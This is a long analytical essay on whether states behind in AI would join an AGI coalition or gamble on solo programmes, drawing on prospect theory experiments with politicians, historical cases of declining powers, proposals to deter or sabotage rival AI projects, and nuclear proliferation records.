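A government deciding about AGI could overweight or underweight a small chance of success. It has never seen any country's AGI programme succeed or fail, so it has to rely on written estimates, which should make overweighting more likely. But officials who remember several failed national technology programmes, and no successful ones, may dismiss a small chance they should take seriously.

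The experiments also gave people exact odds, which no government has for AGI. Tversky and Kahneman note that people usually prefer betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones, but often make an exception for subjects in which they feel competent. A government that is very confident in its own laboratories might therefore prefer to bet on them even if nobody could say how likely they were to succeed. For a government with little AI expertise, the same uncertainty might be a reason to join.

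### Choosing a reference point

Whether a state that is behind feels it has lost something depends on what it compares its position with. If offered 2% of the benefits of AGI, a middle power that has never been near the front in AI may regard them as pure gain, while one that once led an important part of the field may compare the offer with its former position and see a loss. China could compare its position with where it was ten years ago and see a gain, or with that of the United States and see a loss. Expectations can also adjust over time, so a sudden fall may provoke a stronger reaction than a gap that has existed for decades.

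Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that psychologists know a fair amount about how people frame choices but have no formal theory of it. Political scientists who use prospect theory therefore have to infer a leader's reference point from the historical record. Jeffrey Taliaferro has argued that officials start risky interventions in distant regions because they refuse to accept a loss of power or prestige. Jack Levy, one of the theory's main advocates in international relations, suggested that leaders who have lost territory, reputation or domestic support tend to take excessive risks to recover it, which assumes that their reference point is still what they used to have.

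Rose McDermott applied the theory to the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France sent troops to Egypt after it nationalised the canal. She considered their intervention risk-seeking and the United States cautious for staying out. Barbara Farnham compared two decisions by one leader, Franklin Roosevelt, who first refused to intervene in the Munich crisis of 1938 and then changed his mind.

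An analyst who already knows what a leader did can choose a reference point to fit that decision. In the AGI example with weighted probabilities, a state with a 3% chance of success gambles if its reference point is 0 or 20 but joins if it is 5. An analyst could therefore explain either decision without changing the offer or the odds. For Japan in 1941, an analyst could set the reference point at the empire Japan already held or at the one its leaders had hoped to build.

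O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, makes the related complaint that most of the decisions researchers cite as risky were ones that leaders later regretted. A study might examine Kennedy's support for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, but not his naval blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis, which also carried great risks but succeeded. O'Neill suspects that researchers treat failure as a sign that a leader liked risk, although a sensible decision can also turn out badly.

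For AI, a researcher could avoid some of this by recording a state's reference point before any coalition makes an offer. National targets, budgets and private planning documents would help, although a government may announce a target that its own officials don't expect to meet. The researcher could then predict whether the state would see a particular share as a gain or a loss, and check the prediction against what the state did. If a leader rejects the offer and then gives a speech about national decline, the speech would be much weaker evidence, because the leader may be trying to justify the decision.

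### Does the theory hold up?

A large study has replicated the basic results of prospect theory. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 20 questions in the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums of money to current values. Each question offered a choice between two financial prospects.

With all countries combined, answers to 15 of the 16 questions that had shown a clear preference in 1979 leaned significantly in the same direction. The theory also depends on contrasts between questions, such as whether people take more risks when the same amounts become losses, and 12 of 13 contrasts held in the combined data. However, 77% of the measured effects on individual questions were smaller than in 1979.

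The tendency to play safe with gains and take risks with losses, known as the reflection effect, was the least consistent effect. Across questions and countries, 73% of tests of it succeeded, but one succeeded in only 16% of countries. Overweighting of small probabilities appeared in all 19 countries, including China. This matches the worked example, where overweighting did more than the loss frame to make the state gamble.

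Ruggeri and colleagues point out that a successful replication doesn't settle every criticism of prospect theory, because some critics accept the results but explain them differently. The study's participants had a median age of 29, were well educated, and made choices about money only for themselves. Heads of government are older, have advisers, and make decisions that affect millions of people.

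### Experiments with politicians

In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament similar choices, some involving real money and others involving invented political situations. The politicians departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

Linde and Vis also investigated what politicians count as a loss when a choice affects both votes and policy, and votes appeared to matter more in setting the reference point. A prime minister might therefore feel an unpopular coalition share as a loss, even if it gave the country more than it had before. This feeling would add to the incentive to gamble that comes from wanting to stay in office, and the two would be hard to tell apart because both depend on how voters react.

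*How politicians make decisions under risk*, another experiment with working politicians, also found that their choices violated expected utility theory, though less than students' choices did. The politicians were less cautious than the students about gains and less willing to gamble when facing losses.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common errors of judgement as other people. Whether a question described gains or losses strongly affected the risks the politicians took. They were also more likely than others to keep investing in something because they had already spent money on it, and to stick with whatever policy the question presented as the existing one.

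An experiment by Sheffer and Loewen (2019), which included results for 139 members of parliament, shows how such a question works. In one version, 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B carries a 33% chance that nobody will die and a 66% chance that 600 people will. Framed as gains, the same choice would be between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The expected number of deaths is practically the same for every option, so someone who gambles in one version and chooses the certain outcome in the other is responding to the wording.

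A government could present a coalition share as a gain, by saying that joining gives the country 5% of AGI, or as a loss, by saying that it gives 95% to foreigners. But the other errors that Sheffer and colleagues found may matter just as much. A government that has already spent billions on a national programme might continue it because of the money spent, even if nobody thinks of the coalition's offer as a loss. If a government has no programme and already relies on foreign AI, its preference for existing policy would favour joining.

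The results may differ partly because of who goes into politics. *In a league of their own* raises this possibility and notes that earlier studies disagree about whether experience brings people's decisions closer to expected utility. The experiments also used different tasks and comparison groups, so politicians could be less prone than students to one error and more prone than the public to another.

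### Do leaders respond differently from the public?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered a larger body of evidence from experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. According to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022), he compared 162 effects and found a statistically significant difference between the groups in 39 of them. After a correction for the differences that so many comparisons would produce by chance, 19 remained, or about 12% of the total.

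Guntermann and Lenz found a reason for caution in concluding from this that leaders and the public respond alike. The two groups may look similar because neither paid much attention to the experiment. After removing 23 effects that didn't properly test a political response, they found that only 28 of the other 139 were significant in the public samples and only 30 in the elite samples. After the correction, 43% of the remaining comparisons showed a gap where the public had responded, and 63% did where the elites had responded.

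Those percentages probably exaggerate the gaps. In some of the experiments selected because elites responded strongly, that response will have been due to chance, and chance is unlikely to have strengthened the public's response in the same experiments. The numbers are also too small to support a firm conclusion, as Guntermann and Lenz acknowledge.

They combined similar effects into 90 comparisons between elites and the public. Before the correction, the two groups differed in 27 (41%) of the 66 comparisons that did not involve a well-established psychological bias, but in only 5 (21%) of the 24 that did. Elites and the public therefore seem to differ less on the kind of behaviour that prospect theory describes, though many of these experiments may also have failed to affect either group.

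Together, the experiments give reasonable grounds to expect individual leaders to overweight small chances and to respond to losses. But none of them gave a leader a real choice between a coalition and a national programme. The effect could be much larger or smaller in such a choice, especially if the leader has months to decide and a finance ministry checks the figures.

### Can a state have an attitude to risk?

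Even if every leader behaved as prospect theory predicts, calling a state risk-seeking might not mean much. O'Neill's main objection is that the term needs a unit of measurement. Preferring $100 to a coin flip between nothing and $200 counts as risk-averse only because the step from $0 to $100 is the same size as the step from $100 to $200. Most foreign policy decisions have no such unit. Nobody can say whether the step from losing a war to staying at peace is as large as the step from peace to victory.

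Whether a government counts as risk-averse or risk-seeking can depend on the unit used to measure outcomes. Suppose a government considers a guaranteed 200,000 advanced chips exactly as good as a coin flip between 10,000 and 1 million. The coin flip yields 505,000 chips on average, so the government is risk-averse when outcomes are measured in chips. But suppose also that each tenfold increase in chips improves AI by the same amount. The coin flip then brings, on average, the same improvement as 100,000 chips. The government values the coin flip at twice that many chips, so the same choice is risk-seeking when outcomes are measured by the quality of its AI.

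The numbers 5 and 100 in the worked example have the same weakness. They could stand for money, but a coalition share might also include votes, security guarantees and access to a model. If these have no common unit, nobody can say whether a state that rejects the share is taking more risk than the share's value justifies. O'Neill thinks this is a bigger problem for prospect theory than for expected utility, because prospect theory's central claims are about attitudes to risk.

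This criticism doesn't apply to the break-even probability, because it doesn't require a common unit. O'Neill suggests using it to compare decision-makers who face matching outcomes. If one government would go alone with a 3% chance of success and another would need 20%, the second is more risk-averse. The comparison doesn't show whether either is risk-averse in an absolute sense, or why they differ.

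A researcher could also compare the same government before and after a rival's breakthrough. If its break-even probability for the same offer fell from 8% to 3%, it would have become more willing to gamble. But the comparison would be misleading if the breakthrough had also made second place less valuable or the coalition's promise less believable, because either change would give the government a reason, apart from any sense of loss, to accept a lower chance of success from its own programme.

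O'Neill also describes a definition of risk-seeking that needs no unit, based on a choice between two lotteries over two prizes. For AGI, the prizes could be a vote on how to use the system and a share of its profits. The first lottery gives a state an even chance of getting both prizes or neither. The second gives it exactly one, chosen by a coin flip. Each prize has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so it doesn't matter which one the state values more. Preferring the first lottery counts as risk-seeking, and preferring the second counts as risk-averse. A government that thought profits were worthless without control might well choose the first.

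A state's decision also depends on whose attitude it reflects. Suppose three factions in a government have break-even probabilities of 2%, 8% and 20%, and all agree that a solo programme has a 5% chance of success. If they decide by majority vote, the state joins the coalition. If a reshuffle gives the first faction control of the decision, the state goes alone. An observer might conclude that the state had become more willing to take risks, even though no faction had changed its attitude.

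A group can also take risks that most of its members dislike. Stone (2009), in *Risk in International Politics*, argues that representative governments spend too little on public goods that protect people against risk, even when voters are risk-averse. This is partly because inequality makes the benefits of such protection very uneven, so the typical voter prefers less of it than would be best for the country. Similarly, a country of cautious people could turn down an AGI coalition if most of the coalition's security benefits went to a minority.

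Some researchers do assign attitudes to whole states. Weitsman and Shambaugh's *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (2002) found that democracies were more risk-averse, while states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with stable governments. It used an indicator developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose 1985 measure O'Neill had criticised. That measure treats a state as cautious if its policies leave other states little to gain by attacking it, but a state might be in that position through luck, or because the policies suited it for other reasons.

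Psychology is easiest to apply when one person decides. In *Who Ups the Ante?*, a dissertation on personality and foreign policy, Gallagher found that leaders' willingness to take risks influenced their decisions to use force, although the results for particular personality traits were mixed. An autocrat choosing between a coalition and a solo programme might therefore behave much like a participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the politicians from the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and Israel who took part in these experiments all work in parliaments, where no single member could make that choice alone.

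## What declining powers have done

Experiments with individual politicians can't show how a whole government behaves when it expects to lose its place in the world. There is some historical evidence, but most of it concerns wars, and many of the states that started them were in decline but still strong.

### Fighting now for fear of being weaker later

Jack Levy described the preventive motive for war in a 1987 article on declining power. A state sees its military strength slipping relative to a rising rival's and fears what the rival will do later, so it fights while its chances are still good. The two states may fight even if they have no dispute that would justify a war today because, as Powell argued, the rival can't make a binding promise to behave well later.

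Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each of them 100 and gives the winner the whole territory. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance from next year onwards.

| Declining state's choice | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Fight this year | 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 |
| Take this year's whole yield, then whatever its weaker position can secure | 100 + (0.3 × 900 − 100) = 270 |

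Both states would do better under a peaceful deal than in a war. Over the ten years, the deal would give the declining state 550 instead of the 500 it expects from war, and the rising state 450 instead of 300. But from next year the rising state would need to concede only 170 to prevent a war, and the declining state fights because it foresees that the rising state would then have no reason to concede the rest.

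A state that is already far behind might have a 5% chance of winning this year and a 4% chance next year. Its position is still getting worse, but fighting would be worth −50, so it keeps the peace unless peace would be worth even less. The preventive motive is therefore strongest when a state still has a good chance of winning but expects that chance to shrink, unlike the motive to gamble for resurrection.

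Several well-known theories predict that decline leads to war. *Twilight of the Titans*, by MacDonald and Parent, summarises the main ones and then argues against them. Robert Gilpin thought that declining powers had few alternatives to war, because vested interests would block reform at home, allies would cheat, and giving up commitments would show weakness. Dale Copeland reasoned that a state in deep decline expects to be attacked later, so it has the best chance of survival if it fights first. Concessions would only leave it weaker when the attack came. Organski and Kugler expected the rising state to start the war, once it had nearly caught up with a dominant state that refused to make room for it. Their theory would apply more to China, which is behind in AI but might close the gap, than to a country that is falling further behind.

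MacDonald and Parent object that war rarely solves the problem of decline. A shallow decline isn't bad enough to justify a war, while a deep decline usually has economic and social causes that victory wouldn't remove. A rising rival also has good reasons to wait, and its growth may stall before it overtakes anyone. Sparta, the original example of a power that fought because it feared a rival's growth, beat Athens but later lost to Thebes and Macedon.

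### Germany's submarine campaign of 1917

By the end of 1916, Germany had failed to break the French army at Verdun, and its civilians were going hungry under the British blockade. Germany offered peace talks on December 12. President Woodrow Wilson, whose country was still neutral, then asked both sides to state their terms. The Allies refused Germany's offer before the end of the month.

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of Germany's naval staff, proposed sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. In a memorandum of December 22, he calculated that submarines could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten away at least two-fifths of neutral traffic. He expected this to cut the shipping that supplied Britain by 39% after five months and force Britain to make peace. He wrote that Germany should do everything it could to avoid war with the United States, except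 give up the campaign. He also thought the war had to end by autumn 1917, because a longer war would exhaust all sides, which would be a disaster for Germany.

The Kaiser approved the plan on January 9, 1917, and the campaign began on February 1. The men behind the decision had different views of its odds. Holtzendorff was confident of success, so he did not consider it a long shot. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg expected war with the United States but said that things could not get worse. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the campaign and called it Germany's last card, but he gave way when the generals and admirals insisted. Hindenburg and Bethmann Hollweg were relying on Admiral Holtzendorff's advice that they would probably win, even though they sound like gamblers for resurrection.

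Holtzendorff's forecast of the sinkings was roughly right. German submarines sank more than 600,000 tons a month on average over the first six months of the campaign. But he misjudged how the British would respond. They organised convoys, controlled their food supply and grew more of their own grain. The United States also declared war on April 6, 1917. A lagging state could make the same mistake if it assumes the leader in AI will carry on as before, whatever anyone else does.

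Whether the campaign was still the least bad option depends on the alternatives. A compromise peace through Wilson was possible in principle, although the two sides' war aims left little room for one. Germany could also have waited. Revolution broke out in Russia in March, weeks after the campaign began, and Britain was running short of money to pay for American supplies. Germany might have been in a stronger position by the summer if it had kept the United States out of the war. Hindenburg was wrong that things could not get worse, because Germany could still lose American neutrality. Goemans emphasised the leaders' fear of what would happen to them after a disappointing peace, which may help explain why they gave so little weight to waiting.

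### Japan's attack in 1941

Japan's leaders were more openly pessimistic. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, which had been supplying about 80% of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets and soon stopped selling it oil. At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil reserves would last about two years, or a year and a half in a war, and that he couldn't be sure of winning one. In September he compared Japan to a seriously ill patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might survive if he had a very dangerous one.

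Japan's planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, as the United States finished the ships it was building. On November 1, ministers and military chiefs considered three choices: avoiding war and enduring the hardship, deciding on war at once, or preparing for war while continuing to negotiate. The finance and foreign ministers questioned the need for war. Nagano replied that there would be no better time to fight later, and the group chose the third option. Four days later, the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

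The falling naval ratio and shrinking oil reserves gave Japan a clear preventive motive. But in Levy's account, a declining state fights because its chances are still good, and Nagano could not promise victory even in 1941. Japan was already far behind the United States in industrial strength and was about to lose a temporary military advantage, so its attack was both preventive and a gamble.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 also rested on a miscalculation. A plan of mid-November relied on seizing the resources of Southeast Asia, on Germany defeating Britain, and on Americans then losing the will to continue, rather than on conquering the United States. The Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the attack made Americans far more determined to fight.

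Besides going to war or running out of oil, Japan could have withdrawn from China and Indochina, as the United States wanted. The United States was prepared to discuss renewed trade in return. Tojo argued that leaving China would waste the sacrifices of more than four years of fighting and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. War was arguably the least bad option, but only for someone who had already ruled out withdrawal. The feeling of loss discussed in the previous section may have led Tojo and others to rule it out.

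The oil embargo shows how a rival can create a deadline. If the United States cut a lagging state off from advanced computer chips, that state might have to start an ambitious AI programme while its existing chips were still useful, or give up the idea. The comparison is imperfect because a navy can't leave port without oil, but a country can still run many AI systems on old chips and may find other suppliers.

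Germany's and Japan's decisions show that officials sometimes choose a gamble knowing that it may ruin their country. They don't show whether a state would reject a dependable offer of a good share in the postwar order, because neither country had such an offer.

### Powers that cut back

Most great powers that lost ground responded less dramatically. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compares 18 cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. It counts a case if a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. At least one other state had already overtaken each of these countries, so they resemble states that are behind in AI more than a leader that only fears losing its place.

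MacDonald and Parent studied how often declining powers retrenched, or reduced their foreign commitments to match their reduced power. Their Belfer Center summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives the main results.

| Outcome | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| State retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 |
| Retrenching state later regained its rank | 6 of 15 |
| War broke out close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 |

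The ranges reflect cases that are hard to classify. Democracies and other regimes were about equally likely to retrench. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and much less likely to escalate one.

Over five years, declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8% on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1%. Declining powers' military spending rose by 2.2% on average, compared with 8.4% for other great powers, although MacDonald and Parent describe declining powers as cutting it. Many of them were therefore slowing their military growth, which is a mild form of retrenchment.

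Declining powers' behaviour towards allies is the closest parallel to joining an AI coalition. The average great power signed 1.75 new alliance agreements in five years, while those in steep decline signed 3.6. The states declining fastest also retrenched most. If desperation usually led to gambling, we would instead expect these states to refuse to depend on partners and to take the greatest risks.

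MacDonald and Parent add that no state that failed to retrench regained its rank. This is weaker evidence for retrenchment than it sounds, because if 15 states retrenched, only three did not. If each of those three had the same 40% chance of recovery as the others, there would still be a 22% chance that none recovered. States with better prospects may also have found it easier to retrench.

### How the cases differed

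MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book used a revised list of 16 cases involving nine great powers. According to *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (Ma 2020), a Chinese review of the book, it classified a decline as shallow if the country's share of the great powers' total output fell by less than 2 percentage points in the five years after it lost rank, medium if the share fell by 2 to 4 points, and deep if it fell by more. MacDonald and Parent then compared military spending, troop numbers, alliances and disputes, and studied six of the cases closely.

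| Case | Depth of decline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1872 | Shallow | Retrenched and partly recovered |
| Britain, 1908 | Shallow | Retrenched further, with more potential allies |
| Russia, 1888 | Medium | More successful abroad than at home |
| France, 1893 | Medium | More successful at home than abroad |
| Russia, 1903 | Deep | Avoided lasting reform at home and suffered a major failure |
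| France, 1925 | Deep | Could not build alliances strong enough to contain Germany |

Both states in deep decline retrenched less than the theory predicted. A state may therefore want to cut back but fail because its government can't reform or no strong ally will help. A state that is behind in AI could have the same trouble if only a weak coalition would accept it.

According to the book, a country is also more likely to retrench if it has capable allies, if invasion is unlikely, and if leaving one region won't undermine its position in others. Leading powers tend to be slow to act because they still think of themselves as strong. These conditions suggest that a middle power with reliable security guarantees would accept a junior role in AI more easily than China would.

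Ma mainly criticizes the book for explaining how declining powers retrench without establishing when they would choose war instead. Britain after 1946 and the Soviet Union after 1987 both behaved more aggressively than the theory predicted, though neither started a preventive war. Only three of the book's 16 cases came after the Second World War, and the six it studies in detail all came before. Nuclear weapons may have changed how states choose between retrenchment and war since then. They make invasion less likely, but Ma suggests that this security could also encourage leaders to take risks.

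### Disputes over who was declining

In *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), a debate about the original article, Haynes also criticized the choice of economic output as the measure. MacDonald and Parent replied that output is objective and that other measures can't be compared across countries and periods.

The historian Philip Zelikow agrees with their general conclusion but not with this reply. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), he points out that by their measure neither China nor the United States ever declined. Yet tens of millions of Chinese people starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962, when China's power relative to the United States was presumably falling. Mao Zedong's government responded aggressively, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the Cultural Revolution weakened China again, Mao retrenched and sought better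 relations with Washington, so decline alone can't explain both responses.

Zelikow would prefer to count the periods when a country's own leaders seriously debated its decline, since leaders act on what they believe. That would add Germany before the First World War. On July 7, 1914, soon after promising to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Bethmann Hollweg talked with an aide about Russia's fast-growing military power and Austria's growing weakness. Zelikow doesn't think Bethmann Hollweg was planning a preventive war at that point, but the fear affected how the crisis developed.

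Russia recovered partly by retrenching after Japan defeated it in 1905. It reduced its ambitions in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy, and by 1912 its national income was 97% of Britain's. Such a recovery can frighten another state into taking risks, so one country's caution doesn't guarantee that its rivals will be cautious. Zelikow still expects that a list based on beliefs would reinforce MacDonald and Parent's conclusion, even if it were three times as long.

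Castro's *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?* is much more critical. Only one of the original 18 cases involved a dominant world power, and several involved what Castro considers middle powers, such as West Germany in 1967. He argues that these cases are weak evidence of how the United States would react to China, because a middle power can rely on a stronger country for protection and a dominant power can't. The mix of cases is an advantage when applied to AI coalitions, because most of the countries that might receive an offer are middle powers, and evidence that middle powers usually adapt to decline applies to them more directly than evidence about empires.

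Castro also stresses that a state's reaction depends on who is overtaking it. Britain could accept the rise of the United States far more easily than the rise of Nazi Germany. Similarly, a Canadian government might accept a small share in an American-led AI project, while the Chinese government would find the same share intolerable.

Retrenchment is hard to interpret because cutting back in one area can free resources for a risky effort in another. Britain withdrew forces from some regions in the early twentieth century partly to concentrate them against Germany. Similarly, a state that closed embassies and froze its army's budget might be saving money for a solo AI programme.

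### What famous wars leave out

To estimate how often declining states gamble for resurrection, a researcher has to start with all the states that declined, including those that did nothing memorable. Histories of such gambles seldom discuss these cases, such as West Germany in 1967. The wars of 1917 and 1941 are famous because declining or desperate states took terrible risks, so studying only those wars can't show how common such risks are. In MacDonald and Parent's original list, war followed closely in at most four of 18 cases, or 22%, and the declining state didn't necessarily start it.

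Their list has the opposite bias, however. A state that starts a preventive war and wins may keep its rank, so it would never appear in a list of states that lost theirs. The list also leaves out governments that feared a future decline, as Germany's did in 1914. The true share of threatened states that fought could therefore be higher than the share in the list.

In a 2015 statistical study of shifting power and preventive war, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated the shifts in power that states could expect, instead of counting only shifts that had already happened. They found that larger expected shifts went with a higher risk of war. This doesn't contradict the finding that most declining powers retrench. If an expected decline doubled a state's annual risk of war from 1% to 2%, the increase would matter a great deal, but 98 out of 100 such states would still stay at peace that year.

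Other researchers have tried to measure willingness to take risks separately from power. Paul Huth, Scott Bennett and Christopher Gelpi (1992) studied disputes between great-power rivals from 1816 to 1975 and argued that an uncertain international system affects leaders differently depending on their attitude to risk. Such measurement is difficult because, as O'Neill pointed out, a government's attitude to risk is hard to separate from its circumstances. Japan's decision in 1941 could have come from leaders who enjoyed risk, or equally from cautious men who believed that waiting would ruin them.

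### Attacking the leader's project

A state that is behind in AI could try to stop the leader instead of racing or joining it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime based on this threat. They reason that a rival that controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so other states would feel threatened either way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

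An attacker could start with spying and then secretly damage a model or its training data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and after that use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training an advanced model is unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault.

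Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could attack it during construction. The researchers conclude that mutual vulnerability already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing which actions would provoke an attack and by putting data centres far from cities.

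Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of such a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, including over nuclear-armed states. If China's leaders believed this too, they would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it finished. They might risk a limited attack, hoping the fighting would not escalate.

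Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but only if the two countries were dangerously close. Good security might stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

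The last of those three conditions suggests which lagging states would prefer sabotage. A state that is close behind may keep racing because it might win, while one that is far behind has less to gain from its own programme and more from stopping the leader's. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how governments would behave, because players in a game don't face real casualties.

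Sabotage can appeal to a state that would never gamble on racing. Suppose a world without AGI is worth 20 to a lagging state, the coalition offers it a share worth 5, and it gets nothing if the leader succeeds without it. If retaliation for sabotage would reduce its payoff by 4, sabotage is better than the share when it has more than a 45% chance of working. At a 50% chance, sabotage would be worth 6 (0.5 × 20 − 4), compared with 2 for the solo programme in the earlier example, which had a 3% chance of success.

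But if retaliation would cause a loss of 30, sabotage would be worse than accepting the share, even if it were certain to work. The benefits of sabotage may also be temporary, because the leader can repair a damaged data centre and train the model again. A coalition could make sabotage less attractive by offering a larger share, but that might encourage other states to threaten sabotage too.

### Doubts about the threat

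In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could carry out a decisive attack. Each would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and he thinks neither could do that without nuclear weapons. Neither government would know exactly when to attack, because intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable and no obvious line separates ordinary AI from a dangerous bid for power. If both sides were constantly ready to attack, a false alarm could start a war.

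Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other could strike back after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, the threat of striking first is supposed to keep the peace. He wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while spreading out, hiding and defending their own.

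Mazarr's argument depends partly on how AI develops. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to improve some fields long before others, so no single moment would leave a lagging state facing immediate defeat. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too, and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. If progress is gradual, China would have little reason for a desperate attack, but Mazarr accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change this.

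Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful, for a different reason. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see clear evidence of it, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. An AI race could also make existing disputes more dangerous, especially the one over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

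Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a different gamble, in which a government keeps racing despite the risk of losing control of its AI. They compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who considered falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a risk of more than 10%. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton, before the first nuclear test, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

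### The danger to a laggard's own programme

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about the superpowers, but they say that a state should expect its AI project to be disabled if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. That would apply to a lagging state that seemed about to overtake the leader. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, although China was far behind. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm, which later damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, is a precedent for sabotaging a weaker state's project.

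Let m be the probability that rivals disable a solo programme that would otherwise succeed. If a losing state gets nothing, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (s + c) / ((1 − m)V)

where p* is now the chance of success the programme would need if nobody interfered. With the original share of 5, a cost of 1 and a prize of 100, the results are:

| Chance that rivals disable a successful programme | Break-even probability |
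| --- | --- |
| 0% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% |

Sabotage is especially damaging to a lagging state that gambles, because the gamble relies on a small chance of a very good result. Rivals have most reason to attack when that result seems close, and they can ignore a failing programme. The state would therefore lose many of its best outcomes and keep nearly all of its worst ones, which defeats the purpose of choosing a risky method.

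The coalition's project may be vulnerable too. If rivals had a 50% chance of disabling it and the same chance of disabling the solo programme, the share would be worth only 2.5 on average, and the break-even probability would be 7% instead of 12%. The threat of sabotage is therefore a reason to join mainly when the solo programme would be easier to attack. A coalition with data centres in several countries might be safer, but if it excluded China, China would probably still consider sabotaging it.

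Mazarr's doubts about attacking hundreds of sites in a superpower apply less to a middle power with a few large data centres and no nuclear weapons. The United States would be unlikely to bomb an ally, but covert sabotage or a refusal to supply chips might be enough. If states could stop any bid for dominance, a lagging state would have less reason to fear coming second, and so less reason to gamble. But if they could stop only weaker countries, the leader would keep its advantage and the others would fear coming second as much as before.

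## What states did when they were behind in earlier technologies

Nine countries built nuclear weapons after the United States did, including China, whose programme the US government had considered trying to cripple. Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a country trying to build AGI alone, because they were secret, expensive and meant to free a country from depending on a stronger one. In computers and airliners, governments that were behind more often copied the leader, worked with other countries or tried a different technology.

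### How often nuclear programmes succeeded

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored starting a nuclear weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. Another summary of the paper gives the number of programmes as 16 rather than 17.

Deciding whether a country is only exploring nuclear weapons or has launched a programme takes judgement. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which relies on Bleek's data, counts a country as pursuing weapons if it has an active programme to acquire them or to become able to build them at short notice. It counts a country as "considering" them if its leaders only study the idea or improve the country's general nuclear skills.

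Fourteen countries explored nuclear weapons without launching a programme, and seven launched one without getting a weapon. Not all of the seven stopped by choice. Iraq, for example, lost its programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa is not among the seven, because it built several bombs before dismantling them.

If we leave out the United States, which was not behind, nine of 16 programmes succeeded, or 56%. This rate is far above the break-even probability of 6% in the earlier example. It probably overstates the chances of a typical country, because governments that expected to fail had less reason to start. But it suggests that most states that launched nuclear programmes were not betting on a small chance of success. They also knew after August 1945 that a bomb was possible, whereas nobody yet knows how to build AGI.

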